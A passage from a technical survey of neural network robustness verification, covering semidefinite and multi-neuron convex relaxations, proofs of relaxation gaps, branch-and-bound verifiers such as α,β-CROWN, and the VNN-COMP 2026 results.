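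With several layers, the relaxation is usually loose for the target problem too. Zhang's simplest example is ReLU(ReLU(x)), which is the same function as ReLU(x) but has a looser relaxation. If x lies between −1 and 1, the true output at x = 0 is 0, but the sphere formula for one ReLU allows an output of up to 0.5. A second ReLU raises this bound to 0.65, because the first output is now a vector that need not be parallel to e, and its extra length adds to the error. Constraining the first output to lie between 0 and 1 lowers the bound to 0.60. Raghunathan and colleagues include such limits at every layer, and found that the certificate failed on more than 90% of images without them.

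Zhang also tested the target problem on a convolutional network for MNIST, with 1,000 instances for each setting. The relaxation could reach a 100% success rate when the problem involved only the first layer, but with two or more layers it was never exact.

### An exact convex problem that is still hard

We can also read the relaxation's matrix as a table of averages over a mixture of states. In the toy network, the best matrix corresponds to an equal mixture of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). In the first state, y1 is about 1.71, but a real ReLU would output 2. In the second, y1 is about 0.71, but a real ReLU would output 0. The product y1(y1 − z1), which is always 0 for a real ReLU, is −0.5 in the first state and 0.5 in the second. The relaxation allows this because it only requires the product to be 0 on average.

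Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, trace relaxation gaps to this kind of cancellation and show how to rule it out. They describe each neuron by y and y − z, which are both non-negative for a real ReLU. They then require the matrix to be completely positive, meaning a mixture of states whose entries are all non-negative. Products of non-negative numbers can't cancel, so if their average is 0, they are 0 in every state. Further constraints make every state satisfy the equations of the linear layers, so each state is a real computation of the network. A mixture's average margin can't be lower than the lowest margin among its states, so the relaxation's minimum equals the true minimum.

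This completely positive program is convex and has no relaxation gap, but it is intractable because checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Convexity guarantees that a local minimum is a global one, but an algorithm also needs a fast way to test whether a point is feasible, and Brown and colleagues' formulation moves all the hardness of verification into that test.

Their formulation is useful mainly as a starting point for approximations. The simplest, called the doubly non-negative relaxation, requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite and all its entries to be non-negative. In the toy network's semidefinite solution, the average product of y1 − z1 and y2 − z2 is −0.21, so the non-negativity condition excludes that solution.

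*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tested this relaxation on small networks with random weights. On networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the paper's method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. Across wider and deeper networks, the relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances, while the bounds from Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation became looser as the networks grew. It is not yet known whether the relaxation in *(DNN)²* stays this tight on larger, trained networks.

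### Why a factorized solver needs a second proof

The doubly non-negative relaxation needs even more computing resources than the ordinary semidefinite one. When Zhang and colleagues used a standard solver, it ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. They therefore replaced the n × n matrix with a product YYᵀ, where Y has n rows and only two columns. Such a product is automatically positive semidefinite, and the number of unknowns falls from about n² to 2n. In their tests, the solving time then grew much more slowly with the size of the network.

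However, the problem in terms of Y is no longer convex, so a solver can get stuck. It then reports a number that is too high, as a primal linear-programming solver does when it stops early, and may certify a network that is not robust.

The toy network shows the problem when Y has only one column. All the vectors are then parallel, so the solver is back to searching over real inputs. If the inputs range from −1.5 to 1.5, the true minimum margin is −0.5. But a search that starts at (−1, 0) gets stuck, because both ReLUs output 0 at and around that point and the margin stays at 2.5. A second column gives the solver more room to escape but doesn't guarantee that it will.

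A factorized solver therefore needs a separate proof that it has reached the optimum. As with linear programs, this proof consists of multipliers for the constraints. The multipliers define a matrix S, and if they satisfy the usual optimality conditions and S is positive semidefinite, then YYᵀ is optimal for the full convex problem. For the ordinary semidefinite relaxation, usually only one set of multipliers fits a given Y, so the check is quick. Adding non-negativity constraints allows many sets, and the one the solver returns may fail the test even though another would pass.

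Zhang and colleagues search for multipliers that make the smallest eigenvalue of S as large as possible by solving another semidefinite program of the same size as the original, so the saving does not yet extend to the whole procedure. The search can stop as soon as it finds any set of multipliers that works, so faster methods may be possible. Their method reached the optimum of the relaxation in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network, and the check never approved a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of cases, the bound matched the exact answer but the search for a proof ran out of time.

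### Keeping only some of the products

Maleki and colleagues save time by giving up most of the matrix. They keep the triangle for each ReLU and add variables for a limited number of products, at most 32 per hidden layer in their baseline setting. Their selection favours neurons with wide limits and a strong influence on the margin. For each selected product ab, they require that

(entry for ab)² ≤ (entry for a²) × (entry for b²).

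Real values always satisfy this with equality. It is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a semidefinite condition on the whole matrix.

On Grad-NN at ε = 0.1, where a PGD attack showed that the robust accuracy was at most 90%, they report these results:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 12.31% | not reported |
| Second-order cone program | 52.31% | 0.31 |
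| Full semidefinite program | 86.15% | 329 |
| All three in sequence, class by class | 86.15% | 71 |

The second-order cone program is about 1,000 times faster than the semidefinite program and keeps a little over half of the semidefinite program's advantage over the linear program. The sequence in the last row uses a slower method only for rival classes that the faster ones could not rule out. A faster version of its semidefinite stage reduced the time to 45 minutes without losing any certificates.

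The method also runs on convolutional networks, the largest with about 1.05 million parameters. On networks trained for certification, its certified accuracy was within three percentage points of α,β-CROWN's, a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting the problem into cases. Its average accuracy was slightly higher, but on CIFAR-10 it took about 305 seconds per image, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN. For two MNIST networks tested at a larger ε than in training, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12 GB graphics card. The second-order cone program finished but certified only 8% and 7% of the images.

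### A semidefinite bound without a semidefinite solver

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of semidefinite programs to derive a formula on paper, which improves the linear bounds that verifiers such as α-CROWN pass backwards through the layers. It can handle much larger networks because it never solves a semidefinite program for the network.

The improvement applies when the perturbation set is a ball, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A verifier that treats neurons separately first encloses the ball in a box, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. The new formula uses the ball directly, keeping the slopes of the linear bound but replacing its constant term with a better one, and adds only one adjustable parameter per layer. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for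 a single layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at 0, the new constant is the best possible for the given slopes and up to √n times smaller than the old one.

Suppose the inputs of the toy network fill a disc of radius 1 instead of a square. The true minimum of the margin is 0.5, at the input (1, 0). Each ReLU's input ranges from −√2 to √2, so the separate upper lines give y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + √2 and a margin of at least 0.09. But the two ReLU inputs also satisfy z1² + z2² ≤ 2, so they cannot both be at their limits. The SDP-CROWN formula uses this constraint to replace √2 with 1, which gives y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1 and the exact minimum of 0.5.

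Chiu and colleagues compared verifiers on 200 images per network. These are three of their nine networks:

| Network | Upper limit from PGD | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Full semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 53% (0.3 h) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (66 s) | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | too slow |

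The CIFAR-10 network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. On the convolutional networks, SDP-CROWN comes fairly close to the upper limit set by the attack. The full semidefinite program finished only on the small fully connected network, where it certified far more images than SDP-CROWN. Three verifiers that split the problem into cases or add cutting planes also certified more images than SDP-CROWN on that network (36% to 41%), though they took minutes per image. This table therefore gives little direct support to the claim that SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of full semidefinite methods.

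Chiu and colleagues had also retrained all the networks so that their outputs change slowly with their inputs. This suits a much simpler certificate, which multiplies the maximum factors by which the layers can each amplify a change in their input. On the large CIFAR-10 network, this method certified 47.5% of the images in about a second, far more than α-CROWN did.

### A semidefinite bound with a flawed proof

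That simple certificate is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the Lipschitz constant of the margin is at most L, no perturbation of length ρ can lower the margin by more than Lρ. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proposed LipSDP, a semidefinite program that computes a tighter L. In the tests by Chiu and colleagues, LipSDP certified at most two percentage points more images than the simple product, and on some networks it took over an hour.

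LipSDP relies on the fact that the slope of a ReLU or tanh always stays between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by Δz and its output by Δy, then

Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

The program gives each of these inequalities a non-negative weight and looks for weights that prove the smallest L. Fazlyab and colleagues offered three versions, and the most accurate one also used an inequality for pairs of neurons:

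(Δy1 − Δy2)((Δz1 − Δz2) − (Δy1 − Δy2)) ≥ 0.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this second inequality is false. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1, so the left-hand side is (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper prints −2 for twice this quantity, which should be −3, but only the sign matters.) The slope condition holds for each neuron, but the two neurons are on different parts of the activation curve, so the condition need not hold for the difference between their changes.

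Pauli and colleagues also built a small network for which the published theorem gives a wrong answer:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2, this function is close to a cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. The inputs of the two neurons always change by the same amount, so Δz1 − Δz2 = 0, and the false inequality becomes −(Δy1 − Δy2)² ≥ 0. This forces both outputs to change equally. Since f depends only on their difference, f would be constant under this constraint, and LipSDP would certify any positive L as a Lipschitz bound. A robustness certificate based on that L could cover any radius.

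The false inequality removed real behaviour of the network from the feasible set, so the program was no longer a relaxation, and part of its apparent gain in accuracy came from unsoundness. The inequalities for single neurons are correct, and Pauli and colleagues kept the version that uses only those. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) does the same and notes that this avoids the counterexamples.

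## Relaxing many neurons together, and a proof that gaps remain

The maximum of two numbers is a good test for a relaxation, because the right answer is obvious. A network can compute it with one ReLU:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

If x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, so does the output. The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so the upper side of its triangle is y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 gives

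output ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1)/2,

which is 1.5 at the input (1, 1), although the true output never exceeds 1. At that input x1 − x2 is 0, where the triangle is loosest, and it lets y rise to 0.5.

The triangle relates y only to the difference x1 − x2. But x1 is at most 1, so y cannot exceed 1 − x2. Adding this constraint gives the exact upper bound of 1 on x2 + y.

### No network for the maximum suits the triangle

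*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) proves that every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum has triangle bounds that are too loose on some box of inputs, so switching to a different network for the same function does not solve the problem. The result also covers interval bounds, CROWN and the other methods that Salman and colleagues showed to be no tighter than the triangle.

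The proof uses a small square on the line x1 = x2. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear, so the square can be chosen so that every ReLU either never switches inside it or switches exactly on the line. Inside this square, Baader and colleagues can replace the whole network with a linear function plus a single ReLU of x1 − x2 without loosening the triangle bounds. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is the one above, and its upper bound on a square with side s is too high by s/2.

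The theorem is about all boxes, which matters because clipping the output gives exact bounds for one box chosen in advance. For example, on the unit square, 1 − ReLU(1 − max(x1, x2)) equals the maximum, and it can't exceed 1 because a ReLU's output is never negative. But on the square from 0 to 0.5, the clipping has no effect, and the triangle bound is 0.75 instead of the true maximum of 0.5.

The failure is surprising because the maximum never decreases when an input grows, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its range there. The triangle does better with a single input, where Baader and colleagues show that every convex or monotone piecewise-linear function has a network with exact triangle bounds. With interval bounds, the same is true of the monotone functions but not of all the convex ones, and |x| is a counterexample.

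### Constraints that link neurons

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues proposed k-ReLU in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). The method relaxes k ReLUs in the same layer together. Two ReLUs have four on/off combinations, and in each the outputs are linear in the inputs. A joint relaxation uses constraints on both inputs and both outputs that hold in all four cases.

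In the toy network with inputs between −1 and 1, the two ReLU inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 always satisfy |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which gives the true minimum margin of 0.5.

The tightest joint relaxation is the convex hull of the group's possible inputs and outputs, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them all. Finding it takes a lot of computation when the group is large, so *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates it with a method that works for any activation function. The method proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier verifiers on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks.

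Grouping ReLUs doesn't help with the maximum of two numbers. k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons, and the network that computes the maximum has just one. Mao and colleagues note that k-ReLU therefore returns a bound of 1.5 for every k. The missing constraint, y ≤ 1 − x2, links the ReLU's output to one of the values that feed it.

De Palma and colleagues' tighter linear program, which relaxes each ReLU together with its inputs, has constraints of this kind. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) give a general formula for these constraints in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. For the maximum, it produces y ≤ x1 and y ≤ 1 − x2. They prove that the advantage over the triangle at a single ReLU can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. They also built the constraints into a fast backward procedure like CROWN's, which verified more images in their experiments than solving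 the triangle program exactly.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their method a single-neuron relaxation, but Baader and colleagues classify it as multi-neuron because it considers several inputs jointly. The impossibility theorem for the maximum does not apply to this method.

### A network that defeats every layer-by-layer relaxation

Experiments can't settle whether joint relaxations could always close the gap, because a method that fails might succeed with larger groups of neurons. Mao and colleagues therefore studied the strongest relaxation that handles one layer at a time. It starts from a convex set of values entering the layer and computes the convex hull of all the layer's input-output pairs. No method that groups neurons within a layer can be tighter.

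Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a first hidden layer with two ReLUs:

- u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

The output is |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. A second hidden layer computes the absolute values with four ReLUs, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

If u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is positive, the sum can reach 2. The pairs (u1, u2) the network can reach therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The output is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances from (u1, u2) to (1, 1). The nearest reachable pairs are at distance 1, so the true minimum is 1.

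The input (−1, −1) produces the pair (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both also contains their midpoint (1, 1), which no input produces. The output at that point is 0, so the lower bound can't be higher than 0. If the output were a margin, the network would be robust, but no layer-by-layer relaxation could certify its robustness.

Relaxing later layers doesn't remove the error. The relaxation of the second hidden layer starts from the convex set produced by the first and must allow every point in it. Excluding (1, 1) would take a constraint that refers back to x1 and x2, and the second layer's relaxation has none. In general, if a network applies f1 and then f2, the lower bound is at most the minimum of f2 over the convex hull of f1's outputs.

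The gap can be as large as one likes, even with a single input. Let x lie between −1 and 1, with u1 = ReLU(x + 1), u2 = ReLU(x) and

output = 2T|u1 − 1| + 2T|u2 − 0.5|.

As x increases, (u1, u2) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another straight line to (2, 1). The lowest output along this path is T. The midpoint between the path's endpoints is (1, 0.5), where the output is 0, so the gap is at least T.

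A large T also scales up the true outputs, which here range from T to 3T. Mao and colleagues address this with a separate theorem about relative error, proving that the computed range of outputs can be wider than the true range by any factor. Their results also hold for networks with other non-polynomial activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh.

### Relaxing many layers at once

A relaxation can also span several layers, so that its constraints link the inputs, u1, u2 and the output directly. Taking the convex hull over the entire network gives an exact bound, because the lowest margin in a set is also the lowest margin in its convex hull. But Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that producing this relaxation is no easier than the original verification problem. A compromise would be to cover most of the layers at a time, say 90%.

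Mao and colleagues prove that covering a fixed fraction of the layers at a time is not enough, for any fraction below 100%. They take a network like the ones above and insert layers between its two parts that pass the values on unchanged. The one-input example has five layers if we count linear steps and ReLU steps separately. Adding 55 pass-through layers makes 60, so a relaxation that covers 54 layers at a time, or 90%, never covers layers from both parts at once. It therefore still allows every point in the convex hull between the two parts, including (1, 0.5), and the gap can again be as large as one likes.

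A verifier could easily detect and delete such layers, and nobody has a reason to add them. The theorem limits what a method can guarantee for every possible network, but we can't infer from it how loose the method would be on a trained one.

### How universal the barrier is

Mao and colleagues call their result the universal convex barrier and say that it essentially rules out complete verifiers based solely on a convex relaxation. More precisely, they explain in their discussion that for every relaxation of the kind they study, every input region and every size of error, the relaxation has a larger error on some network. Many networks have no gap. For example, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact for every network with one hidden layer, including the toy network, because only a linear step follows the convex hull.

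The barrier also does not apply to the completely positive program of Brown and colleagues, which is convex and gives the exact minimum for any ReLU network. The two results are compatible because the program has variables for products of neurons from all the layers at once, which puts it in the same category as the convex hull of the whole network.

In the two-input example, the point (1, 1) is an equal mixture of the real states (2, 0) and (0, 2). A layer-by-layer relaxation passes only this average to the next layer, which computes an output of 0 from it. In the convex hull of the whole network, each state keeps its own output. Both outputs are 2, so the mixture's output is also 2.

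Exact verification is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no relaxation solvable in polynomial time is exact for every network. Mao and colleagues' theorem does not depend on P ≠ NP, and it applies even to relaxations that take exponential time, provided that they cover only part of the network's depth at once.

### Networks that suit a joint relaxation

The choice of network matters more for joint relaxations than for the triangle. The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the maximum of x1 and x2. A verifier that relaxes its ReLU together with the inputs gets exact bounds on every box, which the triangle cannot do with any network that computes this maximum. Mao and colleagues extend the result to the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1. Their network compares the first two numbers, then compares the larger one with the third, and so on. The largest number so far varies independently of the remaining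 numbers, so the relaxation loses no precision from one comparison to the next.

They also state a more general theorem, that for any network and any single input region, some other network has the same outputs on that region and exact layer-by-layer bounds. Their construction adds neurons that carry a copy of the input through every hidden layer, but it does not seem to work as described. In the one-input example, the midpoint between the states for x = −1 and x = 1 now includes a copy of x with the value 0. This midpoint still lies in the convex hull, and the output there is still 0.

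The theorem is nevertheless true, because clipping achieves the same thing. If the outputs of a network f range from m to M on the region, the network

M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f − m))

has the same outputs there, and even interval bounds return exactly m and M. But to build it, one has to know the answer already. And since interval bounds are enough, the general theorem doesn't reveal any advantage of joint relaxations. The example with the maximum of two numbers does, because there a single network has to work for every box.

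### Fewer pieces when the input is split

A verifier can also remove a gap by splitting the input region and bounding each piece separately. In the one-input example, splitting at x = 0 is enough because each half of the path is a straight line, so its convex hull contains no unreachable points. More generally, Mao and colleagues prove that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any piece whose image stays convex through every layer.

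A verifier that uses the triangle and splits until no ReLU is unstable needs one piece for every on/off pattern that occurs in the region. Mao and colleagues prove that a joint relaxation never needs more pieces than that. (They describe the number as strictly lower, but their proof allows it to be equal.)

Their example of a large saving is again the maximum of d numbers. That network has 2^(d−1) on/off patterns. A triangle-based verifier that starts by splitting on the first comparison has to work through all of them, while the joint relaxation needs no split. For ten numbers, that is 512 pieces against one. However, much of the saving depends on the order of the splits. If the verifier starts with the last comparison, one of the two pieces needs no further splits, because the last number is the largest there and the output is that number. Continuing backwards in this way takes only d pieces,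 or ten in this case.

### Methods from 2026

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) relaxes only a few well-chosen neurons together. The method picks two or three unstable neurons from one layer, using a score adapted from the rules verifiers use to decide where to split. It then computes joint constraints for this group and relaxes every other neuron separately. The groups have to be small because the number of constraint directions grows quickly, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

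They added the method to the verifier Marabou, where it replaces only the first round of bounds. The test consisted of 344 robustness questions about MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours for each:

| First round of bounds | Questions solved | Average time per solved question |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron separately | 202 | 751 s |
| A few neurons jointly | 301 | 619 s |
| Nearly all neurons jointly | 94 | 4,622 s |

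Of the 99 additional questions, 65 came from a single network with eight hidden layers, so the gain varies a lot between networks. Relaxing nearly all neurons jointly usually took too long, but on one network it solved all 36 questions, while the partial method solved 29 and separate relaxations solved 10. The average times are hard to compare because each method solved a different set of questions.

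*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) instead treats some neurons exactly. The usual exact encoding has one 0/1 variable for each unstable ReLU, but the paper shows that the last hidden layer needs only half as many. Minimizing a weighted sum of ReLUs already pushes the output of each ReLU with a positive weight down to max(0, z), so the two lower sides of the triangle are enough. Only ReLUs with negative weights need a 0/1 variable. For the maximum, only those with positive weights need one, so each ReLU needs the variable in only one of the two problems.

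Their verifier applies this to the whole network by treating each layer in turn as if it were the last. The resulting tight limits on the neurons make some later neurons stable. An incomplete version of the verifier had a higher success rate than PRIMA and took 44.6% less time.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on SDP-CROWN for ball-shaped perturbation sets. SDP-CROWN had worked best on networks retrained so that their outputs change slowly as their inputs change. A layer's weights turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which may be long in some directions and thin in others. SDP-CROWN encloses it in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which can be far too wide in the thin directions. The new method keeps the tilted shape, which preserves information about how the neurons' inputs vary together. The best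 bound for this shape would require a large semidefinite condition. The method instead uses a simpler condition that implies it, so the bound stays valid but may be looser.

These are their results for four networks without the special retraining:

| Network and training | Upper limit from PGD | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98% | 3% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
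| MNIST, on attacked images | 98.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 75.5% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, on attacked images | 63.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

Without splitting, the new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks. On the retrained networks, where SDP-CROWN was already fairly tight, it certified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more images. On the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the share of images certified with splitting is still about 14 percentage points below the share that the attack failed to break.

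## Splitting the problem until the bound is tight

Branch and bound closes the gap that a convex relaxation leaves. It splits the problem into cases until it has certified every case or found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with CROWN's linear bounds, won VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, in July 2026.

### The procedure on the toy network

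For a ReLU network, branch and bound works as follows:

1. Use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set.
2. If the bound is positive, stop, because the network is robust.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron with input z and divide the perturbation set into a piece where z ≤ 0 and a piece where z ≥ 0. The neuron is linear on each piece, so it no longer needs a triangle.
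4. Bound the margin on each piece. Drop the pieces with a positive bound, and split the others on another neuron.

The proof is finished when no pieces remain, because together they cover the whole perturbation set.

The toy network's margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). With inputs between −1 and 1, the linear program gives a bound of −0.5. Branch and bound turns this into a proof after two splits:

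| Piece | Linear lower bound on the margin | Its minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.5 | certified |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | −0.5 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | certified |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 | certified |

Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first ReLU is exact, but the second is still relaxed to a triangle. At the input (1, 1), the triangle allows the second ReLU to output 1, although its real output is 0. The second split removes this error. The bounds on the three pieces prove that the network is robust, and the lowest of them, 0.5, is the true minimum margin.

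If the inputs range from −1.5 to 1.5, the last piece has a minimum of −0.5, for example at (1.5, 0). No neuron on that piece is still relaxed, so that point is a real adversarial example. Because a network has finitely many ReLUs, the procedure is complete, meaning that it always ends with a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time and uses the split constraints in its bounds.

A branch-and-bound verifier can also stop early and still return a valid bound, which is the lowest bound among the pieces it has not split further. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) stopped its verifier early and certified more images than a semidefinite verifier, in about a thousandth of the time.

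### What α, β and cutting planes add

Earlier verifiers often bounded each piece with a linear-programming solver, which can easily include a split's constraint, z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0. CROWN's backward pass is much faster and runs well on graphics cards, but it cannot enforce this constraint. It can treat the split neuron as linear, but it still minimizes over the entire box of inputs, including those outside the piece.

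The β parameters fix this. Suppose the backward pass has produced a linear lower bound L(x) for a piece where z ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the function L(x) + βz is also a valid lower bound on the piece, because βz is never positive there. Outside the piece, βz can be positive, which raises the function where a low value would be irrelevant.

As an example, take the bound 1.5 − x1 − 2x2 on the piece x1 + x2 ≤ 0, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Its minimum over the whole square is −1.5, at the input (1, 1), which is outside the piece. Adding β(x1 + x2) with β = 1 leaves 1.5 − x2, which has a minimum of 0.5 and certifies the piece. With β = 0.5 the minimum is −0.5, which is still valid but not good enough. (The proof for the toy network doesn't need β, because each of its three final bounds is positive over the whole square.)

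The β parameters are multipliers like those in the dual of a linear program. The verifier improves them with a few steps of gradient ascent, along with the α parameters, which are the slopes of the lower lines that α-CROWN already adjusts. If the splits that define a piece contradict each other, the piece contains no inputs, and increasing β can raise the bound until the verifier discards it.

Wang and colleagues show that with the best α and β, this gives the same bound as a linear program with the split constraints, if both use the same limits for the hidden neurons. Their complete verifier was up to a thousand times faster than earlier ones that used linear programming. In principle, α and β can also tighten the limits of every hidden neuron after each split, which would give a tighter bound than the usual linear program. But Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, report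 that this takes too much computation in practice, so existing implementations calculate these limits once at the start and keep them.

Their own method, now part of α,β-CROWN, uses the split constraints to shrink the box of inputs. Suppose a split requires x1 + x2 ≤ −1 on the square from −1 to 1. Since x2 is at least −1, x1 can be at most 0, and likewise for x2. The box shrinks to a quarter of its area, and the verifier can update every neuron's limits by evaluating its stored linear bounds on the smaller box. In one example with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per piece, compared with 10 seconds for a new backward pass. On some benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of pieces by up to 96%. The method doesn't help with the toy network's first split, because the half of the square where x1 + x2 ≤ 0 still touches all four sides.

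α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several neurons and hold for every real state of the network. One example is y1 + y2 ≤ 2, the joint constraint that certified the toy network without any splits. Cutting planes add computation to each bound, but they can save many splits. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its limits to an exact mixed-integer solver.

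### Exponential growth

Each split can double the number of pieces, so a network with n unstable neurons may need up to 2ⁿ pieces. For 50 neurons this is about 10¹⁵, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than 35 years. Branch and bound is practical only when most pieces get a positive bound after a few splits.

The choice of neuron therefore matters. One common rule is to quickly estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound and choose the best. Another is to use these estimates to make a shortlist, then compute the bounds for each split on it. But no rule avoids exponential growth on every network unless P = NP. Xu and colleagues halved the number of 0/1 variables in the last hidden layer, but they also prove that, if P ≠ NP, earlier layers need a 0/1 variable for every unstable neuron.

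Two of the competition's benchmarks show that the difficulty of verifying a network depends only loosely on what it computes. One uses Relusplitter, a program that adds unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, but SuperSimple, a basic verifier that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved only 52. The other benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as the hardness proof of Katz and colleagues does. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 instances, many in less than a second, so these formulas are evidently far from the worst case.

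### How the competition scores its entrants

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's rules and results. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organizers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for proving a true property or finding a valid counterexample to a false one, and nothing for an unknown result or a timeout. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

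The organizers then rescale each benchmark's points so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the results. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum was 2,400. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. These are its results on seven of the benchmarks:

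| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84.4% |
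| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The text classifiers make up almost a third of all instances and more than half of the refutations. Without them, the share of solved instances would be 91%. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 168 belong to the last four rows of the table, and another 22 involve image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The time limit partly explains these failures. It was 100 seconds for CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the vision transformers, and averaged 30 seconds for CORA, whose designers wanted to reward speed.

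The rescaled score doesn't measure how much of a benchmark a tool has solved. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of 45 properties and proved none, but it still got 100 points because no other tool did better. We also can't measure progress by comparing scores from different years. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025 under the same scoring rule, but that the regular track had only 16 benchmarks that year. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

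### Filtered test images

A solve rate also depends on how a benchmark's designers chose its instances. For CIFAR-100, they left out images that ordinary CROWN could certify and kept only a small proportion, around 18%, with known adversarial examples. They filtered Tiny ImageNet in a similar way. For the vision transformers, they kept only images that a simple linear bound could not certify and for which a strong PGD attack found no adversarial example.

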